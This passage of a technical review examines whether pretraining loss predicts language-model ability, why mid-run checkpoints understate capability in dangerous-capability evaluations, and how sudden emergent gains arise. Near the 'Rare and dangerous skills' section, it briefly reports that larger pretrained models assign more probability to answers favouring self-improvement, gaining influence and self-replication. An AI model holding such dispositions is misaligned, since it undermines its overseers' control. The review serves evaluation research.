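To test what the models had learned, the researchers froze the parameters and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that measures how easily the answer can be extracted from the models' internal representations. At nearly equal pretraining loss, larger models did better by 6.9 points on the grammar data, 4.5 on the hidden-state data and 2.0 on the OPT data. Within a run, accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, so later checkpoints were more accurate than earlier ones with the same loss.

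Liu and colleagues' explanation is that many solutions, or settings of the parameters, can predict the text equally well, but random variation between training batches tends to push a model towards flat ones, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. In the paper's experiments, flatter solutions had more useful representations. A larger model can represent every solution a smaller one can, and others that may be flatter. Liu and colleagues also interfered with this process by training one model with an additional objective designed to spoil its representations. It reached a loss of 3.206, almost the same as an ordinary model's 3.204, but scored 42.3% on a probe where the ordinary model scored 49.2%.

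Du and colleagues reply that large language models are normally far from the saturation regime, where loss is near its minimum, and that they studied prompted models rather than fine-tuned or probed ones. Both points are fair. Loss hardly varies in the saturation regime, so anything else that affects performance becomes visible, whereas in ordinary training differences in loss may be large enough to hide those other effects. The reply limits where the result applies, but it doesn't show that size has no effect at equal loss in ordinary training.

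*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026) found that the relation between loss and ability can even change direction. Sagawa and Kojima trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols and tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's properties. They compared seven finished models of different sizes, with up to 204 million parameters. Separately, they followed one model with 4.9 million parameters through 17 checkpoints, including its untrained starting point.

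Across model sizes, lower loss mostly went with better performance. But within the single training run, linear probe results got worse on 26 of the 36 tasks as the loss fell. The earlier example of drinking and anxiety showed the same kind of reversal. Someone with only the finished models would have expected more training to help.

There are several reasons not to expect the same in a frontier language model. The chemistry models were tiny, and the run went through the same data four times. Performance peaked before the first pass was over, and Sagawa and Kojima suggest that further training made the model too specialised in filling in hidden symbols. They also kept the learning rate constant after its initial rise, so the late checkpoints did not benefit from a falling one. When they fine-tuned the whole model instead of probing it, performance mostly levelled off early. Still, the study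 clearly shows that the two comparisons can give opposite answers for the same kind of model trained on the same data.

### The influence of training data

The recipe matters even to someone who accepts that loss determines ability within one family, since each recipe could have a different curve. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured how far various choices shift it. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and changed one factor at a time, where the available models allowed. Instead of accuracy, they used a task loss like the one in the model ladders, *L*_test, and related it to the loss on general text, *L*_text, by

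*L*_test = *K*(*L*_text − *E*_text)^κ + *E*_test

where *E*_text and *E*_test are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus could reach, and *K* and κ are constants fitted to the data. If a change of recipe has no effect on the relation, models trained with the new recipe fall on the old curve. They may learn faster or slower, but a given loss on text still goes with the same loss on the test.

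Changing the training corpus moved the curves substantially, while changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved them only a little. The effect was small even when the researchers replaced Llama, a transformer like most current language models, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Model size, the amount of text a model could process at once, and ordinary optimizer settings made almost no difference.

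The table shows four of their models after training on about 8 billion tokens, each with around 420 million parameters. C4 is a general collection of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is a collection selected for educational content. Lower is better in every column.

| Architecture and training corpus | Average loss on general text | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Loss on PIQA answers |
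|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, yet the one trained on educational pages is far better at predicting the answers to MMLU's exam questions. It is slightly worse at HellaSwag and at PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the results much less than replacing the corpus. The exact size of the MMLU gap is not very reliable, because a slightly smaller Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu had an MMLU loss of 3.52 even though its loss on general text was only 0.09 higher.

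These findings support Du and colleagues when models are trained on the same data, but show that matching by loss can go badly wrong when the data differ. In the terms of ageing research, differences in training data create a cohort effect, which matching by loss doesn't remove. Two models from different developers, or from different years at one developer, may have equal losses on the same public text because one is better at chemistry and the other at dialogue.

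The training data can also change during a run. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in two stages on different mixtures of text. In the first stage, its test scores rose as its loss fell. In the second, lower final training losses went with worse scores, and the report suggests that the second mixture may have been a poor match for the tests. If a developer ends pretraining on specially chosen data, as most now do, the relationship between loss and ability seen in the main stage may not hold in the last one, even though the model is the same.

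### Architecture, shape and optimizer

Work on mixture-of-experts models gives reason to doubt Mayilvahanan and colleagues' view that other architectures would be unlikely to change their conclusion much. This design, now standard among leading models, uses only a few of a model's experts for each token. For *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many such models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the width, the number of experts and the number active for each token.

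On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, which mostly test knowledge and common sense, scores followed training loss whatever the proportion of active experts. On two sets of mathematics problems, however, models with the same training loss solved more problems if they used more computation per token. This was also true when Nakamura and colleagues included checkpoints from the middle of training. Adding experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed always reduced the training loss, but beyond some point it made the models worse at predicting the solutions to these problems. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at test time removed the pattern.

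*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found a similar exception. In most of its tests, performance closely followed pretraining loss at every level of sparsity (the share of the model that stays inactive). But sparser models did worse on reading comprehension at similar loss, perhaps because they use less computation on each question. The two studies suggest that a model can lower its average loss by storing a lot of knowledge in experts it seldom uses, without improving as much at tasks that need many steps of computation.

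A model's shape may matter for the same reason. Two models with the same number of parameters can have many narrow layers or a few wide ones. For *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072, and published more than 4,000 checkpoints. Deeper models had lower loss and higher benchmark accuracy than shallower ones trained with about the same compute. Among the models with around one billion parameters, the one with 18 layers was more accurate than the one with 8, and the one with 36 was more accurate still.

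Since the deeper models also had lower loss, this alone doesn't show that shape matters at equal loss. But McLeish and colleagues found more scatter around the relation between loss and benchmark error than an earlier study had, which they attribute to the variety of shapes. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) separates the effects of shape and loss more clearly. A model with 64 wide layers reached a markedly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers on the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on the tests.

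Developers usually make their larger models both deeper and wider, so a cross-size comparison measures the effects of depth and size together. Depth doesn't change during a training run, so an early checkpoint of a large model has more layers than a finished small model with the same loss. If depth helps reasoning beyond its effect on loss, the small model's results will understate what the checkpoint can do.

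Gemstones also shows how much a fitted trend can depend on which checkpoints are included. McLeish and colleagues estimated how the best model size grows with compute. With all checkpoints, one of their methods implied that the best model for ten times the compute has about 2.9 times the parameters. With only checkpoints from after 120 billion tokens, the same method implied 6.3 times the parameters. Another method was less sensitive to this choice. The slope of a graph that mixes model sizes and stages of training can therefore depend on which checkpoints are included, even when the models are the same.

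Optimizer settings may have more influence than Mayilvahanan and colleagues found. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares five groups of models. Within each group, the models share a family, size and number of tokens per parameter, and differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Lower loss usually meant better performance on later tasks, but some models with similar losses performed differently, and in three groups a model with lower loss could do worse. *Nexus* (2026) reports that a modified optimizer improved test performance while leaving pretraining loss nearly unchanged. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried only a few common settings and measured loss on the answers. Settings chosen to improve what a model can do later are a harder test of whether equal loss makes models comparable.

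### Abilities that improve at different rates

Even on a single corpus, abilities needn't improve together. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. Instead of looking only at the average error, they tracked the ratio between the errors on two kinds of text as compute, *F*, increased:

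error on one kind / error on the other = γ*F*^Δβ

Here γ sets the initial gap and Δβ is the difference between the rates of improvement. If Δβ is negative, the weaker area catches up. If it is positive, that area falls further behind, although the model may be improving in both areas.

Models' performance on different academic subjects converged as compute increased. On one corpus, the smallest models' loss on MMLU questions was 29% higher for the humanities than for science and mathematics, but with 100 times the compute every subject was within 5%. Regional varieties of English did not all converge. The gap with American English narrowed for Canadian English but widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. On the same corpus as the MMLU figures, models started out slightly worse at Singaporean English than at Nigerian English but ended up better at it.

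Models tended to improve faster on language varieties with more speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties. This is consistent with models gaining less from scale on text that is scarce in their training data, though the number of speakers online only roughly measures how much of each variety a corpus contains.

Held and colleagues then varied size and data separately. When they increased the number of parameters at a fixed number of tokens, the gaps between varieties of English shifted much as they had in the main experiment. When they trained a model with 40 million parameters on more tokens, all varieties improved together and the gaps stayed almost exactly the same. Size and data therefore affected relative performance differently, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that both act only by changing the average loss.

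Of the study's findings, this one bears most directly on training runs, because a run adds tokens without changing the model's size. A reader of a cross-size graph would have expected some varieties to fall behind during training, but in a model of fixed size they did not. However, the result comes from one very small model. Such a model soon approaches the limit set by its size, so its average loss may have fallen too little for the gaps to change visibly.

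### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies held different things fixed. Du and colleagues compared models that shared a corpus and an architecture, and found one curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the corpus and found several. The work on mixtures of experts changed the amount of computation per token, a case Du and colleagues had explicitly left open. These results are consistent with the original, conditional claim, but they contradict the broader claim that any two models with equal loss are equally capable, regardless of who trained them.

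The kind of test accounts for more of the disagreement. Scores on tests of knowledge and common sense followed loss closely in nearly every study, while tests of mathematics, reading comprehension and the quality of internal representations provided most of the exceptions. One possible explanation is that loss reflects how much a model has learned about its training text, while a smaller part of its performance depends on how much computation it can apply to a problem. The effect of that computation would be hard to see when models range from barely trained to highly capable, as in Du and colleagues' graphs, and easier to see when their losses are nearly equal, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

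Du and colleagues found no separation between sizes in their three ordinary models on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The EvoLM comparison seems to conflict with this. By the Chinchilla formula with the refitted constants, the four-billion-parameter model would have the lower pretraining loss at equal compute, about 2.25 against 2.30, yet it solved fewer problems after identical post-training. These values may be wrong because the formula was fitted to other data, and the models also went through a mathematical stage between pretraining and post-training. An experiment could settle the matter by training several sizes on one corpus, with several seeds each, and comparing them at equal loss on tasks that take many steps. Du and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but they don't report repeated runs with different seeds.

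### Rare and dangerous skills

Average loss is a poor direct measure of a rare skill because it covers so much other text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 comes from text about breaking into computer networks. If a model's loss on this text falls from 3 to 2, a large improvement, its average loss falls by only 0.00001. The difference in average loss between two runs that differ only in random seed can be thousands of times larger. A developer could also remove nearly all such text from the corpus and see no change in average loss, even if the resulting model was much worse at breaking into networks.

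Average loss can still be indirect evidence of rare skills, because they draw on common ones. A model that writes better programs and follows longer instructions will probably also be better at attacking a network. Ruan and colleagues found a strong general factor across ordinary benchmarks, which supports this. But the connection depends on the training data, and it is little help in predicting when a model will acquire a particular piece of knowledge it lacks. Network intrusion also takes many steps and relies heavily on post-training, so it is among the tasks for which equal pretraining loss is the weakest evidence that two models are equally capable.

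Measuring loss on relevant text, such as transcripts of successful attacks or expert answers about hazardous biology, avoids the averaging problem but doesn't make models of different sizes interchangeable. The mixture-of-experts models became worse at predicting mathematical solutions while their general loss improved, so a targeted loss can move in the opposite direction from the average.

Little of the evidence concerns AI risk itself, but Held and colleagues measured the probability that their pretrained models assigned to risky answers on questions written to reveal risky attitudes. With more compute, answers favouring self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely, while answers expressing scheming or resistance to correction mostly stayed flat or became less likely. Average loss fell throughout, so it could not have distinguished the two groups. The questions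 also don't test capability, since a small model that assigns high probability to an answer favouring self-replication may be unable to copy itself to another computer.

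## Unfinished schedules and the underrating of mid-run checkpoints

Following one model through training avoids differences of size and recipe, but the learning-rate schedule remains a confounder. Part of a run's improvement comes only once the learning rate is low, so a mid-run checkpoint tends to do worse than a model of the same size that finished training at the same token count. An evaluator who tests such a checkpoint for dangerous capabilities will tend to underrate what the developer already has, which is a more dangerous error than overrating it.

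### Why lowering the learning rate helps

The optimizer bases each update on one random batch of text, so its estimate of which way to move the parameters is partly wrong. A higher learning rate magnifies the error.

Consider a single parameter at a distance *x* from its best value, and suppose the loss exceeds its minimum by ½*hx*², where a larger *h* means a steeper rise. With learning rate η and a random error *e* in the estimate, each update replaces *x* with *x* − η(*hx* + *e*). The parameter approaches its best value but never settles there, because every update adds a new error. If the errors have variance σ², the extra loss averages

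ησ² / (2(2 − η*h*))

which is about ησ²/4 when η*h* is small. Dividing the learning rate by ten removes about nine tenths of the extra loss.

A low rate from the start would make too little progress in directions where the loss falls only gently. For example, a steep direction might have *h* = 1 and a gentle one *h* = 0.001. After 10,000 updates at a rate of 0.1, the parameter in the gentle direction has moved about 63% of the way to its best value, compared with less than 10% at a rate of 0.01. The high rate also causes about ten times as much extra loss in the steep direction, but this dies away within a few hundred updates once the rate drops to 0.01. A run can therefore use a high rate for most of its length and remove the extra loss by lowering the rate at the end.

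The same trade-off appears in real networks, which have billions of directions. According to *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025), a large learning rate reduces the loss quickly but can later make the parameters overshoot and oscillate along sharp directions. Many developers use a cosine schedule, in which the rate after a fraction *x* of the run is the peak rate times (1 + cos π*x*)/2, ignoring a short warmup at the start. The rate is 85% of its peak a quarter of the way through the run, 50% halfway through, and about 2% nine tenths of the way through.

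The learning-rate schedule can also distort the shape of a trajectory. As the rate falls, the loss drops faster than it would from the extra tokens alone, so an ability may seem to appear later than it would in a series of completed runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested how much an unfinished schedule raises the loss by setting cosine schedules up to five times as long as the actual training. The loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% too long, meaning that training stopped before about 80% of the planned run. In another experiment, they compared the loss curves of many runs at 1,500 levels of compute and found the run with the lowest loss at each level. Each of these lowest losses came in the last 15% of a run.

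### The dispute over dividing compute

Unfinished schedules first became controversial in an argument about how a developer with more compute should divide it between a larger model and more text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues took this to mean that, with ten times the compute, a developer should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. They estimated an exponent near 0.5, which means that size and text should each grow about 3.2-fold. They tested the two recommendations at 10²¹ operations by training a model with 4.74 billion parameters, close to what Kaplan and colleagues' formula called for, and one with 2.80 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

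Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had usually trained every model on the same schedule, in which the rate rose for 3,000 updates and then fell to zero by the end of a run of 250,000 updates, or about 131 billion tokens. They reported that results at convergence hardly depended on the schedule. But their analysis of compute also used losses from long before convergence, when the rate was still near its peak. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that these losses were too high and made short training look less effective than it is.

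They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the best division of compute. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Starting from a setup close to Kaplan and colleagues', they trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters on two collections of text, correcting one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each correction.

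| Setup | RefinedWeb text | OpenWebText2 text |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also matching the decay to each compute budget | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted figure was 0.88, which they reduced to allow for an unsuitable batch size. Matching the decay to each budget accounts for less than a tenth of the total fall in the exponent. The last row is stronger evidence that this matching has little effect, since Porian and colleagues reached Hoffmann and colleagues' result with a constant learning rate.

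The long warmup had a larger effect. It lasted about 1.57 billion tokens, which was often at least as long as the best training length for small models at a given budget. These models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, which inflated the best amount of text at low compute and made it seem to grow slowly as compute increased. Warmup is part of the schedule, so Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right if they meant the whole schedule. Porian and colleagues think Hoffmann's team mainly meant the decay, because its supporting experiment varied only that.

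Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also attribute much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, combined with the small size of their models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues' result came from early training curves of runs that had not converged. One reason for caution about the newer explanation, given by Li and colleagues, is that Porian and colleagues fit their laws to only 16 training runs and interpolated losses between checkpoints. Their models were also much smaller than most of Hoffmann and colleagues'.

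Mid-run checkpoints are still not equivalent to finished models. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, learning-rate decay clearly lowered the loss but left the best model size nearly the same. An evaluator can therefore use unfinished runs to choose between model sizes and still underrate every model. Subtracting a fixed amount from each checkpoint's loss wouldn't correct the error, because the benefit of decay grew with compute.

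### Completed runs against checkpoints

Qi and colleagues measured the effect on test scores within the EvoLM suite. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with its own complete schedule, and compared them with checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They presumably used one-billion-parameter models, since the benchmark score at 20 billion tokens matches that of their model of that size. They tested all four models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They then fine-tuned each on the same 100,000 examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. In the columns for 16 tries, a problem counts as solved if any of the model's 16 answers is right. All figures are percentages.

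| Tokens and type of model | Benchmarks, before fine-tuning | MATH Level 1, one try | Level 1, 16 tries | Level 2, one try | Level 2, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, completed run | 46.4 | 2.8 | 17.9 | 3.4 | 15.1 |
| 20 billion, checkpoint | 46.1 | 2.5 | 11.4 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| 40 billion, completed run | 49.4 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 3.4 | 14.9 |
| 40 billion, checkpoint | 49.1 | 1.4 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 8.7 |

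The schedule hardly affected benchmark scores. Doubling the tokens added about three points, so a gap of 0.3 points is equivalent to training on roughly 8% fewer tokens. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 40 billion tokens solved only about half as many Level 1 problems in 16 tries as the completed run.

The checkpoints also give a misleading trend. Between 20 and 40 billion tokens, their benchmark accuracy rose, but their results in 16 tries on MATH problems fell on both levels. Someone following this run with MATH problems would have seen the model getting worse, while the completed runs show almost no change.

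The scores for 16 tries are more reliable than the scores for one. Level 1 has 437 test problems, and with one try at 40 billion tokens, the completed run solved 13 of them and the checkpoint 6, a gap that chance could easily explain. With 16 tries the counts are about 78 and 41, a difference too large to blame on which problems happened to be in the test. But Qi and colleagues report only one run and one round of fine-tuning for each row, so an unlucky run remains possible. They also mention that completed runs and checkpoints differ in data repetition, so the schedule may not be the only cause. All the models were weak and failed most of these easy problems. The checkpoints came from an eighth and a quarter of the way through the long run, and later ones would probably have lagged less. The experiment is good evidence that benchmark scores can hide a large effect, but it doesn't show how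 large the effect would be in a frontier model.

The length of the answers may explain why the two kinds of test disagree. The probability that a model writes a particular text is e raised to minus the total loss over the text's tokens. If a checkpoint's loss on a 100-token solution is 0.01 per token higher than a finished model's, its total loss is higher by 1, so it is about 2.7 times less likely to write that solution. Its success rate need not fall by the same factor, because a model can solve a problem in many ways. A multiple-choice test only requires the right answer to be more probable than the wrong ones, and a small increase in loss that affects all the options similarly will rarely change which is most probable.

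Fine-tuning did not close the gap, even though it usually lowers the learning rate as well. It was short and used a narrow set of problems, so it may have left most of the damage from the high rate in place. Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Checkpoints as data for predicting loss

Choshen and colleagues found that checkpoints improve predictions of loss, which seems to be evidence to the contrary. They fit the loss formula to all but the largest model in each family, then measured how well it predicted the largest model's loss. Checkpoints from the start of training were less useful than later ones. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, the error exceeded 15% when they included every checkpoint and fell to between 4% and 10% when they dropped those from the first 10 billion tokens. They also found that a developer can usually estimate a model's final loss from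 its own checkpoints after about a third of the run.

Choshen and colleagues did not design their test to detect an effect of the schedule. They defined its targets to include the largest model's checkpoints from as early as 30% of the way through training. If unfinished schedules raise the loss of the small models' checkpoints and of the targets by similar amounts, the predicted loss can closely match the targets' loss even though both are higher than they would be with finished schedules. The researchers assumed the schedule's effect was negligible, and suggest that future formulas include it.

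They also judged accuracy fairly loosely, treating an error of about 4% as the best one can normally expect. On a loss of 2.5, that is an error of 0.1, which corresponded to more than a threefold difference in compute in the Chinchilla example. So a checkpoint could be far from its correct place on the graph of ability against compute without raising the prediction error much above the usual level.

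Li and colleagues checked the advice on their own models, which had 12 million to one billion parameters, and on Porian and colleagues' data. They fit formulas to final losses only, to all checkpoints, and to the checkpoints left after dropping the first 10%, 20% or 50% of each run. Including checkpoints brought the recommended division of compute closer to Hoffmann and colleagues' and sometimes made the fits more stable. But they call the benefit unreliable because it depended on other choices in the analysis. Agreement with an earlier study is also weak evidence of accuracy when that study's constants are in doubt.

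These results can be reconciled with those of Qi and colleagues. Checkpoints give a researcher many more data points, which helps in fitting a smooth loss curve even if each point is somewhat too high. But they are less suitable as substitutes for finished models in tests of what a model can do after further training.

### When the test hides the ability

Poor elicitation, as well as the learning-rate schedule, can make an early checkpoint look weaker than it is. Elicitation means getting a model to use the abilities it has, for example by choosing a suitable prompt. An early checkpoint may be able to answer a question but fail to follow the instruction to give the answer in the required format.

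The best evidence from a large run comes from *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on a model trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. The developers tested checkpoints directly on 22 benchmarks. They also fine-tuned a copy of each checkpoint on mathematics, science, code and instruction-following, then tested the copy on a different set of 13 benchmarks.

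Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the direct scores stayed near 61 while the fine-tuned scores rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the direct scores stayed around 65 while the fine-tuned scores rose from 70.5 to 72.9. A developer who looked only at the direct scores might have concluded that training had stopped helping.

The two protocols also ranked the checkpoints differently. Among 13 checkpoints from the first stage of training, the correlation between the rankings was 0.80, and among 10 later ones it was 0.44. The checkpoint at about 5.3 trillion tokens came first in its group when tested directly but third after fine-tuning, while the one at 7 trillion went from sixth to first.

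An unfinished schedule can't explain these differences, because the developers kept the learning rate constant throughout this part of the run. Chance explains some of them, since the direct scores of the ten later checkpoints span only 1.2 points and fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next could reorder them. The developers also did not repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds. But the published scores suggest that fine-tuning revealed a real trend. For the ten later checkpoints, the ranking after fine-tuning correlates at 0.96 with their order in training, compared with 0.42 for the direct ranking.

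Fine-tuning may have taught the checkpoints new abilities as well as revealing ones they already had. The mixture contained 6.3 billion tokens, enough to teach a model a good deal, and later checkpoints may have learned more from it than earlier ones. The distinction may not matter much to a developer worried about misuse, because someone who obtained a checkpoint's parameters could fine-tune it too. But it matters for a graph meant to show when the model acquired an ability in pretraining, since the fine-tuned scores also include what each copy learned afterwards.

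### Fairer tests and what they cost

The most direct remedy for an unfinished schedule is to finish it early on a copy of the checkpoint. An evaluator trains the copy a little longer while lowering the learning rate to zero, then tests it. The main run continues unchanged. In the Gemstones suite, McLeish and colleagues made such a branch every 10 billion tokens up to 100 billion, training each for another 10% of the tokens seen so far. The ten branches required 55 billion extra tokens per model, which adds 55% to a run of 100 billion. Ten separate runs ending at the same points would have needed 550 billion.

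Ten branches would take more compute than a frontier developer could easily spare, but one branch at the halfway point would add only 5% to the run's compute. The result describes a model trained on slightly more text than the checkpoint, and it depends on which text the branch uses. If the developer plans to end the main run on specially chosen data, a branch that uses only ordinary web pages may still understate what the model could do if training ended soon. Because a branch takes so little compute, a well-equipped thief could also finish a stolen checkpoint this way.

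Another option is to keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. The checkpoints before the decay then differ in tokens but not in learning rate, which makes the trajectory easier to interpret. This schedule also saves compute in experiments, because one run per model can supply results for many budgets. Porian and colleagues used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations this way, and about 3.0 × 10²⁰ when each budget needed its own cosine schedule. Evaluations still underrate these checkpoints relative to finished models, so an evaluator who wants absolute scores has to branch a decay run off each one.

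Some methods avoid the separate decay. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) examines an optimizer that needs no schedule and averaging the parameters over recent updates, which cancels some of the bouncing. Both gave strong results at any point in training, though not the best possible. Averaging needs almost no extra compute, so it suits an evaluator who wants to test many checkpoints.

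Brief fine-tuning deals with poor instruction-following and can take little compute relative to a large run. The developers in *No Second Run* fine-tuned the 13 earlier checkpoints with two passes through 6.3 billion tokens and the ten later ones with one pass, for a total of about 228 billion tokens, or 2% of the main run. They gave the earlier checkpoints a second pass because these followed instructions less well, but the difference means scores from the two groups aren't directly comparable. To get a single trajectory, an evaluator would have to give every checkpoint the same amount of fine-tuning, which may be too little for the earliest ones.

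The easiest remedy is to test each checkpoint in several ways and keep its best score on each benchmark. The developers compared protocols such as asking with no examples, giving worked examples first, and measuring the probability of the correct answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the highest-scoring protocol changed during training, so using any one protocol throughout would have underrated some checkpoints. But the best of several noisy scores is biased upwards. If three protocols were equally good and each score had an independent random error of three points, the highest would be about 2.5 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the protocol on half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half, though the result will be noisier.

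## Sudden gains: metric, chance and timing

Even if evaluators test every checkpoint fairly, performance may not improve smoothly. Some abilities stay near chance level through most of a run, or through a whole series of small models, and then improve sharply. Developers would have little warning of a dangerous capability that emerged this way. Researchers disagree about how much of the suddenness is real. A jump between finished models also may not have the same cause as a jump during training.

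### The claim of emergence and the reply

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They concluded that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), a post on the same work, gives the example of multi-digit addition. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with 100 million to 13 billion parameters did about as well as guessing, but performance jumped with the next model, which has 175 billion. That is more than 13 times as many parameters, so even a gradual rise between those two sizes would have looked like a jump on the graph.

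Most of the original evidence came from comparing finished models, one at each size. The definition is also based only on differences between smaller and larger models, so it leaves open whether a large model acquires the ability suddenly during training.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score can still rise sharply when a model's probability of reasoning correctly rises smoothly with scale. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8%, which hardly shows on a graph. As *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the score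 reaches 35%. When the three researchers plotted the same kinds of results with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some jumps might be real.

The same arithmetic applies within a training run, where *p* rises with the number of training tokens instead of the number of parameters. A forecaster who measures *p* directly can therefore get some warning of a sudden gain, whether comparing model sizes or following a run.

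*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that this reply is an argument against the claim that the jumps are inherently unpredictable, not against using all-or-nothing metrics. Those metrics matter for dangerous capabilities because an attacker who completes only nine of the ten necessary steps has not taken over the network. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under a binary metric and gradual under a finer one. A developer can use both metrics without settling that question, the finer one for warning and the binary one for judging whether the model can already do harm.

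### Jumps that a finer metric leaves in place

Du and colleagues tested the reply on checkpoints from their training runs. They rescored two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, first with the probability the model gave to the correct answer and then with the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, then averages over questions. On a question with four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75 and a perfect model scores 0. They report that both measures, like accuracy, began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

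This is good evidence that something other than scoring delays the improvement. It is weaker evidence of a sudden gain, because the researchers plotted scores against loss. Loss falls slowly late in training, so an improvement that looks steep on such a graph may take many billions of tokens.

In some cases, size imposes a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. No change of metric would let a shallower model solve it. But a model has all its layers from the first step of training, so it never crosses this threshold during a run.

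### Two outcomes from one recipe

A third possibility is that the jump depends on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers either to count from one number to another or to add two long numbers. At each model size, they trained 250 models on counting and 200 on addition, varying only the random seed. They trained the counting models on sequences of up to 30 items and tested them on sequences of 60. They trained the addition models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40.

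At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters. Some models had learned a procedure that also worked on longer problems, others had not, and few fell in between. In the addition experiments, the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs both mostly rose gradually with size. But the most common score jumped at the size where successful runs began to outnumber failures.

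Zhao and colleagues also drew curves with one run per size, as most published graphs do. They measured how abrupt each curve was with a quantity called breakthroughness, and how even it was with another called linearity:

breakthroughness = total gain / √(median squared step)

linearity = total gain / √(mean squared step)

A step is the change in score from one model size to the next. If a score rises from 0 to 1 in four equal steps, linearity and breakthroughness are both 4. If the whole gain comes in one of the four steps, linearity falls to 2, while breakthroughness grows without limit because the median step is zero. On the counting task, the runs numbered 93 at each size gave an abrupt curve and those numbered 205 gave a nearly straight one, although the data and settings were the same.

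These two curves are the extremes among 250, so most of the others would have looked less clear-cut. Zhao and colleagues also note that the same seed produces unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes, so the abruptness of the curve for seed 93 isn't a property of the seed. Each curve is in effect made up of one random draw per size, as is any ordinary graph comparing model sizes.

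All-or-nothing scoring did not create the clusters. The researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, averaged over examples. This measure changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The addition runs still fell into two clusters, but in counting the failed runs were more spread out, so the separation was less sharp.

The experiments also revealed a minimum size. Single-layer models counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but none could count beyond those lengths, however wide it was. As the researchers increased depth, very successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers, but it took larger models for most runs to succeed. A researcher with one run per size would probably notice only the later change and overestimate the size the task requires.

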